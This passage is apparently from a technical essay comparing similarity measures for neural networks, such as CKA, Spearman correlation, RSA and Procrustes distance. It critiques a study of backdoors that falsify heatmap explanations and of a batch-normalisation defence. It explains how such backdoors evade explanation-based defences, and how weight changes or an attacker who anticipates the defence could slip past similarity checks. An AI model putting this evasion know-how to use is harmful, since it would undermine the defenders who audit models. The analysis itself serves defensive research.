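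The order of the neurons matters at the output layer, unlike in hidden layers, because each output neuron stands for a class. Klabunde and colleagues point out that measures which ignore this order treat two models as equivalent even if they assign 100% probability to different classes. Suppose a two-class network correctly labels two photographs "stop sign" and a third "speed limit", each with complete confidence, and an altered copy swaps the labels. The copy gets every photograph wrong, but CKA between the two networks' outputs is still 1, while the entry-by-entry Spearman correlation is −1.

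### Comparing distances between inputs

Neuroscientists faced a harder version of the matching problem when comparing a brain with a computational model. A brain scanner records thousands of small volumes of tissue, and researchers had no way to tell which of the model's units corresponded to which volume. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing how each system separates the same stimuli instead of matching individual units.

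Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes a distance between a layer's activity patterns for every pair of inputs. These distances form a square table called the representational dissimilarity matrix. The matrix is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so the entries above the diagonal contain all the information. For *n* inputs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of these entries, or 499,500 for a probe set of 1,000. RSA then lists them for each model and correlates the lists, often with Spearman's coefficient. The two layers can have different widths, and their neurons don't need to match.

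*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains why ranks suit brain data. A scanner measures neural activity indirectly and may distort large and small distances differently, so a model of the brain can correctly predict which pairs of stimuli are further apart but still get the distances themselves wrong. This reason for using ranks mostly doesn't apply to a comparison between a network and its copy, because the activations of both are available exactly. A change in the sizes of the distances is then a real difference between the networks, and there is less reason to discard it by using ranks.

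Nili and colleagues also recommend another rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau_A$, for comparing a model that predicts many equal distances with one that makes more detailed predictions. Spearman's coefficient is more likely to score the simplified model higher even if the detailed one is correct. Kendall's $\tau_A$ takes much longer to compute because it compares the order of every pair of values in the two lists. Exact ties between distances should be rare in a real layer with many neurons, so Spearman's coefficient is usually adequate there.

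The choice of distance determines which changes RSA ignores. With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, rotating all the activations, reordering the neurons or shifting a neuron's output by a constant leaves every distance the same. Multiplying all activations by 3 triples every distance but leaves their ranks the same. Linear CKA ignores the same changes.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a different distance, 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activations across the neurons. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this distance, but rotating the activations can. Adding a constant to a single neuron's output can change it too, since that alters the pattern across neurons for every input. A result described only as "RSA with Spearman correlation" therefore leaves out which distance was used, and that can affect the score a great deal.

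RSA scores can be negative, unlike linear CKA scores. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, correlated dissimilarity matrices from 37 vision and language models with matrices from the brains of people viewing natural scenes. In early visual areas, language models trained to predict the next token scored near or below zero. The researchers interpret negative scores as a systematic mismatch, in which these areas separate scenes by visual features that the language models do not emphasise.

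### The four-row example

The example that gave a CKA of 0.78 had four inputs and two neurons, and the copy tripled the second neuron's output. Flattened row by row, the activations are

$$X: \; 1, 0, -1, 0, 0, 1, 0, -1 \qquad\qquad Y: \; 1, 0, -1, 0, 0, 3, 0, -3$$

In the original, the two entries of −1 share rank 1.5, the four zeros share 4.5 and the two ones share 7.5. In the copy, the zeros keep rank 4.5, but the other entries are no longer tied. From smallest to largest, they have ranks 1, 2, 7 and 8. Subtracting the average rank of 4.5 gives

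$$X: \; 3, 0, -3, 0, 0, 3, 0, -3 \qquad\qquad Y: \; 2.5, 0, -2.5, 0, 0, 3.5, 0, -3.5$$

The products of matching entries add up to 36, and the squares add up to 36 for the original and 37 for the copy. So $\rho$ = 36 / √(36 × 37) = 0.99. Tripling the neuron changed the ranks only by breaking two ties. Multiplying it by 1.1 or by 1,000 would break them in the same way, so $\rho$ would still be 0.99, whereas CKA keeps falling as the factor grows.

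A rotation by 90 degrees has the opposite result. It turns the activations into 0, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 0, with a zero wherever the original has a 1 or −1. Every product of centred ranks is therefore 0, which makes the Spearman correlation 0, but rotation does not change CKA.

We apply RSA with Euclidean distance, numbering the inputs 1 to 4 in row order. In the original, inputs 1 and 2 are 2 apart, as are inputs 3 and 4, and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. In the copy, inputs 1 and 2 are 2 apart, inputs 3 and 4 are 6 apart, and the other four pairs are 3.16 apart. The distance between inputs 1 and 2 is unchanged, but it drops from joint largest to smallest because all the other distances grew. The distance between inputs 3 and 4 is still the largest. The contributions of these two pairs to the correlation cancel, so $\rho$ is 0.

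The table adds both Spearman scores to the CKA scores for the changes considered earlier.

| Change to *X* | CKA | Spearman, entry by entry | Spearman, Euclidean distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all activations by 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the two neurons | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 5 to every output of the first neuron | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Add a duplicate of the second neuron | 0.95 | undefined | 0.98 |
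| Multiply the second neuron's outputs by 3 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Set the second neuron's outputs to 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

The rotation would give −0.5 instead of 1 with the correlation distance that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used, although that distance is very crude for a layer with only two neurons.

CKA and RSA with Euclidean distance start from the same six distances here, so the gap between 0.78 and 0 comes entirely from how they process them. Ranking explains part of the gap, since the Pearson correlation between the two lists of squared distances, which doesn't use ranks, is 0.45. The rest comes from CKA's centring of the matrix, which removes each input's average similarity to the others before the comparison.

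Ranks also make the RSA score change in jumps. If the second neuron's output grows by a factor of 1.7, RSA is 0.98 and CKA is 0.90. At a factor of 1.8, CKA is 0.88 but RSA is 0. RSA drops because the four middle distances exceed the distance between inputs 1 and 2 once the factor passes √3, or about 1.73. With thousands of distances, the ranks would usually change at many different factors, so the score would fall more smoothly.

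### What ranks discard

Ranks stay the same under any increasing transformation, such as doubling or cubing every weight, so a Spearman coefficient of 1 does not mean that the layer still produces the same output. Suppose the final layer of a two-class network scores "stop sign" one point higher than "speed limit". Softmax converts this gap to a 73% probability of "stop sign". If all the layer's weights and biases double, the gap becomes two points and the probability 88%, yet Spearman's coefficient is 1 for both the weights and the outputs. Uniform rescaling does not change CKA either, but cubing the values would usually lower it.

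The same goes for a change to a single weight. If the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 become 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 40, their order stays the same, so $\rho$ is 1, while the Pearson correlation falls to 0.78. An attacker could make the largest weight in a layer a hundred times larger without lowering the entry-by-entry Spearman correlation.

Even changes that alter the order of the weights have a limited effect on $\rho$ if they involve few weights. A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has 36,864 weights. Making the 100 lowest weights the 100 highest would only reduce $\rho$ to 0.984, however large the new values were. A backdoor that requires changing only a small group of weights could therefore leave $\rho$ high.

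Ranking can also exaggerate tiny changes. Suppose the weights 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 1 become 0.003, 0.002, 0.001, 1. No weight has moved by more than 0.002, and the Pearson correlation is above 0.9999, but Spearman's coefficient is 0.2. If many of a layer's weights lie close to zero, small random movements during fine-tuning can reorder them and lower Spearman's coefficient, even though these movements may hardly affect the output.

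These disagreements may not appear when comparing real weights. Kadir and colleagues computed CKA and Spearman correlation on the layer weights of attacked networks and found very similar results. This would be expected if the attack changed the weights only slightly and in no particular pattern. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution and fine-tuning adds random noise with a tenth of their spread. Spearman's coefficient would be about 0.995, and CKA on the weights arranged as a single column, which is the squared Pearson correlation, would be 0.990. With noise half as large as the weights' spread, the scores would be 0.89 and 0.80. Such agreement is weak confirmation, because both scores reflect the same overall change and can miss the same small group of altered weights.

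### P-values for layer correlations

Software usually reports a p-value along with Spearman's coefficient. It is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the two lists had nothing to do with each other. SciPy computes it by converting the coefficient into

$$t = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and comparing the result with Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve that is close to the normal distribution when *n* is large.

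For a fixed correlation, *t* grows with the square root of the number of entries. In an example from SciPy's documentation, measurements of two substances in seven human livers have a Spearman correlation of 0.7, but the sample is so small that the p-value is 0.08, above the customary threshold of 0.05. For the convolutional layer with 36,864 weights, a correlation of 0.02 gives *t* = 3.84 and a p-value of about 0.0001. Any correlation further from zero than about 0.01 would be significant at the 0.05 threshold in that layer. As SciPy's documentation notes, a small p-value is not evidence of a large effect.

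The p-value is also used to test only whether a fine-tuned copy is related to its original, which is already known because training started from the original's weights. It doesn't measure how much the layer has changed, which is what matters here. For 36,864 weights, correlations of 0.5 and 0.97 both have p-values so small that a computer rounds them to 0, although a layer with a correlation of 0.5 has changed far more. The same limitation applies to the p-values, all well below 0.000001, that Kadir and colleagues report for correlations between explanation maps (images that mark which pixels a network relied on).

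The p-value calculation also assumes that the entries are independent, but a layer's weights are not, because training adjusts them together to reduce a single error. Suppose the 36,864 weights moved in groups of ten, so that each group amounted to a single observation. The layer would then have only about 3,700 independent observations, and the p-value for a correlation of 0.02 would be about 0.2 instead of 0.0001. In a real layer nobody knows the right number of groups, so there is no simple correction.

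The dependence is easier to see in RSA, where changing the activations for one input in a probe set of 1,000 changes up to 999 of the distances. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* used Spearman's coefficient to compare people's judgments of how similar objects are with activity in a visual area of the brain. To get a valid p-value, the researchers shuffled the object labels in one matrix, moving its rows and columns together, and recomputed the correlation. They did this 10,000 times to see what correlations would arise by chance while keeping the dependence between distances intact. Nili and colleagues advise using at least seven stimuli for such a test, because six can be arranged in only 720 ways, and their toolbox requires 20.

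Shuffling corrects the p-value for RSA, but it still only tests whether two representations are related at all. Schütt's *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a resampling method for comparing models with brain data that comes closer to what an investigator needs. The method draws a new set of inputs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score without the distances between an input and its own duplicate. After many repetitions, the spread of the scores indicates how much the result depends on the choice of inputs.

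With this method, an investigator could check whether the gap between a suspect copy's score of 0.97 and a benign copy's 0.99 is larger than a change of probe set might produce. But the method does not account for variation between benign fine-tuning runs. If several benign copies of the same model score between 0.96 and 0.99 at that layer, a score of 0.97 is unremarkable, even if it was measured precisely.

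## The two scores applied to backdoors that falsify explanations

Kadir and colleagues used both scores to find where in a network a particular kind of backdoor is located. These backdoors can falsify the picture meant to show which parts of an image the network relied on. The researchers concluded from layer scores that the attack is located largely in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the outputs of other layers. They then tested a defence that replaces those layers. That test is better evidence for the conclusion than the scores.

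### Heatmaps as explanations

An image classifier outputs a class without giving reasons. A heatmap method assigns each pixel a number for how much it mattered to the output and displays the numbers as colours over the image. If a network labels a photo "dog" and the heatmap highlights only the grass, the user has a reason to distrust the network.

The simplest method uses gradients. With $f(x)$ as the score the network gives a class for image $x$, the heatmap is

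$$h(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

which measures how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the "dog" score were 3 times the brightness of one pixel minus 0.5 times the brightness of another, the heatmap would give the first pixel 3 and the second 0.5.

Grad-CAM, another common method, uses a late convolutional layer. Such a layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over its input, and each filter produces a coarse map called a channel. Grad-CAM weights each channel by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds up the weighted channels and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Its heatmaps show smooth blobs rather than the scattered dots of gradient heatmaps.

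Heatmaps can reveal an ordinary backdoor because they tend to highlight the trigger the network has learned to react to, such as a yellow square. A defence called SentiNet uses this by cutting out the region that Grad-CAM highlights, pasting it onto other images, and checking whether their classifications change. An attacker who wants to evade such a defence has to control the heatmap as well as the prediction.

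### The three attacks

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, introduced the attacks that Kadir and colleagues study. The attacker starts from a trained network and fine-tunes it on a mixture of clean and triggered images. For each image, training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\, E_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \text{dsim}\big(h(x), r_x\big)$$

where $E_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, $r_x$ is the heatmap the attacker wants for that image, dsim measures how much two heatmaps differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. For clean images, the attacker asks for the correct class and the heatmap that the original network would have produced. The three attacks differ only in what they ask for when the trigger is present.

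| Attack | Class for triggered images | Heatmap for triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Fooling | The correct one | One the attacker chooses, such as a square |
| Red Herring | The attacker's | One the attacker chooses |
| Full Disguise | The attacker's | The original network's heatmap for the same image without the trigger |

Simple Fooling therefore changes only the explanation, Red Herring changes both the prediction and the explanation, and Full Disguise changes only the prediction.

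A gradient heatmap is made of slopes, so adjusting it by gradient descent requires the slopes of those slopes, or second derivatives. ReLU consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero wherever it is defined, which gives the attacker too little information to adjust the heatmap. Noppel and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during fine-tuning and put it back afterwards.

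They tested the attacks on ResNet20, a small image network that classified 91.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before the attack. The trigger was a white square with a black border, measuring 4 by 4 pixels in a 32-by-32 image. With a square as Red Herring's target heatmap, the ASR was 100% for all three heatmap methods tested, and clean accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 91.8%. The ASR excludes images that already belonged to the target class, since those would count as successes without any attack.

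Simple Fooling was meant to leave predictions unchanged, but when it used mean squared error (MSE) to compare heatmaps, it lowered accuracy on triggered images. Accuracy fell to 81.6% when the attack targeted gradient heatmaps and 89.3% when it targeted Grad-CAM.

Full Disguise does the most damage to defences that rely on heatmaps. Noppel (2026) tested it against SentiNet in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation that calls the three attacks "prediction-preserving", "dual" and "explanation-preserving". The region SentiNet cut out had an overlap score with the trigger of 0.71 for an ordinary backdoor and 0 for Full Disguise. Noppel also tested Februus, which paints over the highlighted region before classifying the image. It reduced the ASR of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but the ASR of Full Disguise stayed at 99.9%.

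A heatmap attack is usually specific to one method. In Noppel's experiments, a network trained to falsify Grad-CAM heatmaps produced heatmaps with an MSE of 0.043 from the desired picture under Grad-CAM, but 2.315 under the gradient method. Fine-tuning for several methods at once largely removed this weakness. A defender can therefore try a different heatmap method, but the attacker may have trained the network to falsify that one too. Comparing weights does not rely on heatmaps.

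### What batch normalisation does

Batch normalisation usually comes between a convolution and its ReLU. It treats each channel separately and turns a value $x$ into

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction puts every channel on a common scale. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are learned parameters, one of each per channel, which let training choose a different scale and average.

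During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images. The layer also keeps running averages of them, which it normally uses after training. It therefore stores four numbers per channel, but gradient descent sets only two.

In the standard ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, only 1,376 of the 269,722 learned parameters (0.5%) belong to batch normalisation. They have a large effect because they scale and shift every channel that leaves a convolution.

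Suppose a filter's normalised response is 1 on many clean images and 3 on the trigger. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the channel outputs these same values. If fine-tuning changes the parameters to $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = -4$, the values become −1 and 5, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The channel no longer responds to those clean images and responds more strongly to the trigger, although none of the filter's weights has changed. An attack could work this way, at least when the network already has a filter that responds to the trigger.

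### What the layer comparison found

Kadir and colleagues trained ResNet and VGG13 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. ResNet has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, while VGG13 is a plain chain of layers. For each of 36 attacked models, they computed CKA and Spearman correlation between the weights of the original and those of the attacked copy, layer by layer.

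The researchers compared networks with ordinary batch normalisation, networks whose learned batch normalisation parameters were frozen during the attack, and networks without batch normalisation. The core weights, meaning those outside the normalisation layers, stayed closest to the original in the networks with ordinary batch normalisation. They infer that batch normalisation protects the core weights from the attack and that much of the attack is in the normalisation layers. When the parameters of those layers are frozen, the attack has to change the core weights instead.

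The attacks do not need batch normalisation, since they also succeeded in networks without it. At most, the comparison indicates which layers an attack tends to change when normalisation layers are available. Still, an investigator who compared only the convolutional layers would have found the most reassuring scores in the ordinary group, even though its networks had working backdoors.

There is also a reason to expect the pattern. Doubling the output of a filter with 576 weights requires doubling every weight and the bias in a network without batch normalisation, whereas with batch normalisation it only requires doubling one $\gamma$ and one $\beta$. Any fine-tuning that strengthens some channels and weakens others can therefore leave the core weights closer to their starting values, whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

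### No benign control

Kadir and colleagues do not report a comparison with benign fine-tuning, so the scores cannot separate the effect of the attack from the effect of further training. A control would fine-tune the same original models for the same time and with the same settings, but without triggered images. If the core weights again stayed closest to the original in the group with ordinary batch normalisation, the shielding would be a general effect of fine-tuning.

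The scale of the weights could also produce a difference between the groups. During training, batch normalisation divides by each channel's spread, so multiplying a filter's weights by five leaves the layer's output practically unchanged. Networks with batch normalisation can have larger or smaller weights than networks without it and still compute similar things. But both scores depend on how large a change is relative to the spread of the weights.

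Suppose fine-tuning adds random noise of the same size to the weights of two networks, and the first network's weights have five times the spread of the second's. If the noise is a tenth of the spread in the first network, it is half the spread in the second. These are the two noise levels from the earlier example, which gave Spearman coefficients of 0.995 and 0.89. The first network would look much better protected, although the weights of both moved by the same amount.

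This could happen with Adam, the optimiser that Noppel and colleagues used for their attacks. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that takes steps of roughly the same size whether the gradients are large or small. The researchers also tuned the learning rate for each attack and stopped training early once the results levelled off, so attacks could differ in how far they moved the weights for reasons unrelated to batch normalisation. Reporting the spread of the weights and the size of the changes alongside the scores would help to rule this out.

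### CKA treats filters as inputs

CKA usually takes a matrix of inputs and neurons, but a convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array. For example, a layer with 64 input channels, 64 filters and a 3 by 3 grid has a 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 array of weights. This array has to be flattened into a matrix before linear CKA can be applied, and Kadir and colleagues do not say how they did it.

One natural choice is to give each filter a row, which makes a matrix of 64 rows and 576 columns. Another is to give each input channel a row. The weights can also form a single column of 36,864 numbers, in which case CKA is just the squared Pearson correlation. The choice affects the result. Take a small layer with four filters of two weights each, using the numbers from the earlier four-row example:

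$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If fine-tuning triples the second weight of every filter, CKA is again 0.78 with one row per filter, but 0.80 with all the weights in a single column. The same change to the same weights gives exactly 1 with one row per input, though this is an extreme case, because a matrix with only two rows always gives a CKA of 1 unless the rows are identical.

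With one row per filter, the filters replace the inputs used in the usual calculation. CKA then measures whether the same filters resemble each other in the original and the copy. This is different from whether the two layers do the same thing to an image, as the following changes to *W* show.

| Change to the layer | Effect on the network | CKA | Spearman, entry by entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap filters 2 and 3, and rewire the next layer to match | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
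| Swap the two weights within every filter | Outputs change | 1 | 0 |
| Add 5 to the first weight of every filter | Outputs change | 1 | 0.47 |

For an input of (3, 1), the four filters originally output 3, −3, 1 and −1. After the swap within each filter they output 1, −1, 3 and −3, and after the addition they output 18, 12, 16 and 14. Neither change affects CKA, and the same is true when these changes are made to activations.

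Ignoring the order of the columns makes more sense for activations, where each column is a neuron. In a weight matrix with one row per filter, the columns are the connections to the previous layer, so reordering them without also reordering the previous layer's neurons gives every filter the wrong inputs.

Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to make exactly these changes, but they show why Kadir and colleagues go too far in describing similarity between weights as functional similarity. Two layers are functionally similar if they give similar outputs for the same inputs. CKA on weights can be 1 when their outputs are dissimilar, or well below 1 when the networks compute exactly the same function. Spearman correlation suits weights better than CKA as long as the neurons keep their positions, because it compares each connection with the same connection in the other network, but it doesn't measure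 function either. Comparing both networks' activations on the same images would come closer.

### Changes to batch normalisation that both scores miss

Batch normalisation is simpler to arrange because each layer has one list of scales and one list of shifts. If CKA treats each list as a single column, it does not detect two changes that can alter the network considerably. Spearman correlation does not detect them either.

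Uniform rescaling is one change that leaves both scores at 1. If every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in a layer doubles, the layer's outputs double too, but the scores stay the same, as they do when ordinary weights are doubled. The change can still affect later layers. If a later neuron subtracts 3 from one of these outputs before its ReLU, an output of 2 gives an activation of 0, while the doubled output of 4 gives an activation of 1. In a ResNet, doubling also makes the layer's output larger relative to the input that the shortcut adds to it.

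The other change is adding the same number to every shift. Suppose four channels have shifts of 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4, and fine-tuning lowers each by 1, to −0.8, −0.5, −1.1 and −0.6. Both scores are again 1. But if the first channel has a scale of 1 and its normalised values follow a normal distribution, the share of values for which it is active falls from 58% to 21%.

These blind spots can make a changed normalisation layer look untouched, which matters if the attack's changes really are concentrated in these layers. They don't discredit a low score there, because they can't make an unchanged layer look changed. A plain list of the differences in $\gamma$ and $\beta$ would reveal both changes, and with 64 channels a person could read it.

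### Removing the learned parameters

Kadir and colleagues then tested a defence that follows from their inference. It replaces each batch normalisation layer with what they call channel-wise feature normalisation (CFN). With $m$ and $v$ as the mean and variance of the channel's current values, the new layer computes

$$y = \frac{x-m}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}}$$

The defence removes the learned scale and shift. In the earlier example of a channel that became a trigger detector, the outputs would go from 0 and 5 back to 1 and 3 if the mean and variance stayed the same. The defence needs no further training, so someone who receives a suspect network can apply it immediately.

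For Red Herring with Grad-CAM, the ASR fell from 1 to 0.01, although the results table's caption gives the final figure as 0.1. The difference matters because a network guessing at random among ten classes would have an ASR of 0.1, while a healthy network would have one of about 0.01. If a healthy network misclassified 8.1% of images, like the original ResNet20 of Noppel and colleagues, and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign 0.9% of images to the attacker's class.

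This result does not depend on CKA or Spearman correlation, because the researchers changed one kind of layer and observed a change in behaviour. It is much stronger evidence that batch normalisation matters to the attack than a difference in similarity between groups of networks is.

It does not prove that the backdoor was in the learned parameters, though, because CFN also discards the stored running averages, which fine-tuning on triggered images will have changed. The layer updates these averages directly from the data, so freezing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ does not by itself freeze them.

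Using current statistics could also weaken a trigger that acts through weights other than $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the trigger raises its value from 4 to 10. Batch normalisation with the stored statistics turns this into (10 − 4)/2 = 3. If $m$ instead comes from a batch in which every image contains the trigger, it rises to about 10, and subtracting it removes most of the trigger's effect. The ASR could then fall even if $\gamma$ and $\beta$ had never changed.

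Someone with the original network could separate these explanations by copying only its $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the attacked network, then only its running averages, and measuring the ASR each time. They could also put the attacked network's normalisation parameters into the original. If the backdoor came with them, that would directly support the claim that these layers host the attack.

CFN also removes scales and shifts that the original network needed to classify clean images, so its effect on clean accuracy matters. A broken network that labelled every image "frog" would have an ASR of 0 if the attacker's target label were "automobile". Kadir and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for all their defence results, which makes some of the reductions in ASR hard to judge.

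### Where the defence falls short

Kadir and colleagues report that, overall, the defence reduces the ASR by about 99% and the MSE between the original and defended heatmaps by about 91%. The results vary considerably between attacks and heatmap methods. For Full Disguise with plain gradients on GTSRB, the ASR after the defence was still 0.57, so the attacker got the desired class for more than half of the triggered images.

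In that network, much of the backdoor must have survived outside the parameters that CFN removes. The difference may arise because Grad-CAM builds its heatmap by adding up channels, which batch normalisation scales one by one, whereas a gradient heatmap depends on the slopes through the whole network. Batch normalisation might therefore be a more convenient place to make changes when attacking Grad-CAM. The figures of 0.01 and 0.57 cannot confirm this explanation, because they come from different attacks as well as different heatmap methods. It would be useful to check whether the core weights changed more in networks where the defence failed. If they did, the layer scores would have helped predict whether an attack survives the defence.

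The study also uses rank correlation to compare heatmaps, and Noppel notes that several researchers favour comparing explanations by rank. But changing a few entries barely affects Spearman correlation, and a trigger occupies few pixels. Two heatmaps of 1,024 pixels could agree completely except that the 16 pixels under a 4 by 4 trigger are the least important in one and the most important in the other. Their Spearman correlation would still be 0.91, even though only one of them exposes the trigger.

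A measure of only the most important pixels would detect this. In an experiment on malware detection, Noppel counts how many of the ten most relevant features two explanations share. The same count for the 16 most important pixels of these two heatmaps would be 0. A high rank correlation between heatmaps is therefore weak evidence that a defence has restored a genuine explanation.

### Attackers who expect the defence

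In the dissertation, Noppel describes the study as the only recent attempt to clean networks of manipulations that target explanations. Noppel does not repeat the layer comparison or the defence, but notes that CFN changes the network's architecture after the victim has received it, and leaves open whether the defence would work against an attacker who expected it.

The study found that the attacks also work without batch normalisation, so an attacker who is free to choose the architecture can supply a network that has none, leaving CFN nothing to replace. If the victim insists on batch normalisation, the attacker can freeze its parameters during fine-tuning or include CFN in the training, so that the backdoor has to work after the replacement.

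Noppel and colleagues tested an earlier defence that averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy versions of each image. It made a Red Herring attack on gradient heatmaps slightly less accurate, but the attack became fully effective again when they included the averaging in the attacker's training. Nobody has yet reported the equivalent test for CFN, so it has only been shown to work against attackers who did not know that the victim would replace those layers.

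## Changes in behaviour that leave the scores high

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use two terms from statistics to say that a similarity score should have sensitivity, meaning it responds to changes that alter behaviour, and specificity, meaning it stays the same under changes that don't. A score that always returned 1 would have perfect specificity and no sensitivity. CKA sometimes comes close to that because it gives very little weight to the smaller components of a layer's activations.

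### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues tested sensitivity on BERT, a language model whose base version has 12 hidden layers of 768 neurons each. They deleted principal components from a layer's activations one after another, starting with the smallest. To see how much useful information was left, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining activations to tell whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The classifier's accuracy, called the layer's probing accuracy, was 80% for the last layer with no components deleted, compared with 50% for guessing.

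For each measure, they computed the average difference it gave between BERT models trained from different random seeds. They counted a deletion as detected once the measure gave a larger difference than that average.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probing accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
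| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not reflect the change until only about 23 of the 768 components were left. By then, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

PWCCA did best here but worst in a companion test of specificity. For five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed, the researchers compared each layer of one model with every layer of both. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of the two models were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than the seventh layer was to layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Under Procrustes distance, layers of the same model had to be four or five apart before the difference between them exceeded the difference due to the seed.

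The detection threshold suits separately trained networks, but it is lenient for a fine-tuned copy, which usually stays much closer to its original. An investigator would instead compare a suspect copy with benign copies. That would set a stricter threshold, which CKA might cross well before 97% of the components were removed, so the exact figure may not hold for backdoors. However, CKA reacts late because of its formula, and that cause applies to backdoors too.

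### Procrustes distance and the weight of small components

Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings the original's activations *X* as close as possible to the copy's activations *Y*, and adds up the squared differences that remain:

$$\min_{Q}\|Y - XQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|Y^\top X\|_*$$

The last term contains the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For a diagonal matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the diagonal entries. Ding and colleagues first centre both matrices and scale them to a Frobenius norm of 1, so the distance lies between 0 and 2.

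In the four-row example, where the copy tripled the second neuron's output, $Y^\top X$ has 2 and 6 on its diagonal, so its nuclear norm is 8. The squared norms of *X* and *Y* are 4 and 20. Without scaling, the distance is 4 + 20 − 16 = 8. This equals the sum of the squared differences between *X* and *Y*, because no rotation brings them closer. With scaling, the distance is 2 − 2 × 8/√80 = 0.21. The fraction 8/√80, or 0.89, can also serve as a similarity score from 0 to 1. Cloos and colleagues call it normalised Bures similarity, but "Procrustes similarity" is easier to remember. CKA for the same pair was 0.78.

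Both scores ignore rotations and uniform scaling. They differ in how much each principal component counts, and deleting components shows this clearly. Suppose a copy keeps the *k* largest components of a layer and loses the rest. Each remaining component correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the original and not at all with the others, so the numerator in the eigenvalue form of CKA is the sum of the remaining $\lambda_i^2$. Dividing by the two norms gives

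$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}, \qquad \text{Procrustes similarity} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}}$$

where the second formula follows in the same way from the nuclear norm.

In a layer with five components with $\lambda = 20$ and 95 components with $\lambda = 1$, the 95 small components together hold 49% of the variance. Deleting them lowers Procrustes similarity to √(100/195), or 0.72, but lowers CKA only to √(2000/2095), or 0.98.

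PWCCA gives small components even more weight. Its weights grow roughly with a component's standard deviation, while Procrustes similarity's weights grow with the variance and CKA's with the variance squared. This matches the order in which the three measures detected the deletions in BERT.

The same difference appears when noise replaces a component. Cloos and colleagues show that Procrustes similarity then falls in proportion to the component's variance, rather than to the square of the variance as CKA does. In the earlier layer with $\lambda$ values of 10 and 1, replacing the smaller component with noise left CKA at 0.99 but would lower Procrustes similarity to 10/11, or 0.91.

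This matters because small components sometimes hold useful information. Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent to maximise their CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains. The monkeys were watching coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. In one dataset, CKA came close to 1, but a classifier still identified the attended feature less accurately from the optimised numbers than from the recordings.

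They also looked for a score that would guarantee the information was there, but found none that held across datasets. A score of 0.5 based on Procrustes distance was enough for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8. On the dataset where they compared the two measures directly, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but Procrustes scores varied widely when CKA was high. It therefore seems sensible to compute Procrustes distance whenever CKA is high, though one set of monkey recordings is weak evidence for a general rule about networks.

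### Ranking measures by how well they follow behaviour

Deleting components is an artificial change that an attacker is unlikely to make, so Ding and colleagues built a benchmark from models whose behaviour also varied for other reasons. They collected a set of representations and chose a behaviour to measure, such as accuracy on a particular test. The representation with the highest accuracy became the reference. They then computed how much each other representation differed from the reference in accuracy, and how far it was from the reference according to each measure. They scored each measure by the rank correlation between its distances and the differences in accuracy. The correlation is close to 1 if the representations furthest from the reference are also those whose accuracy differs most.

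Here are the Spearman correlations for the language models:

| What varied between representations | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed and layer | Probing accuracy, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
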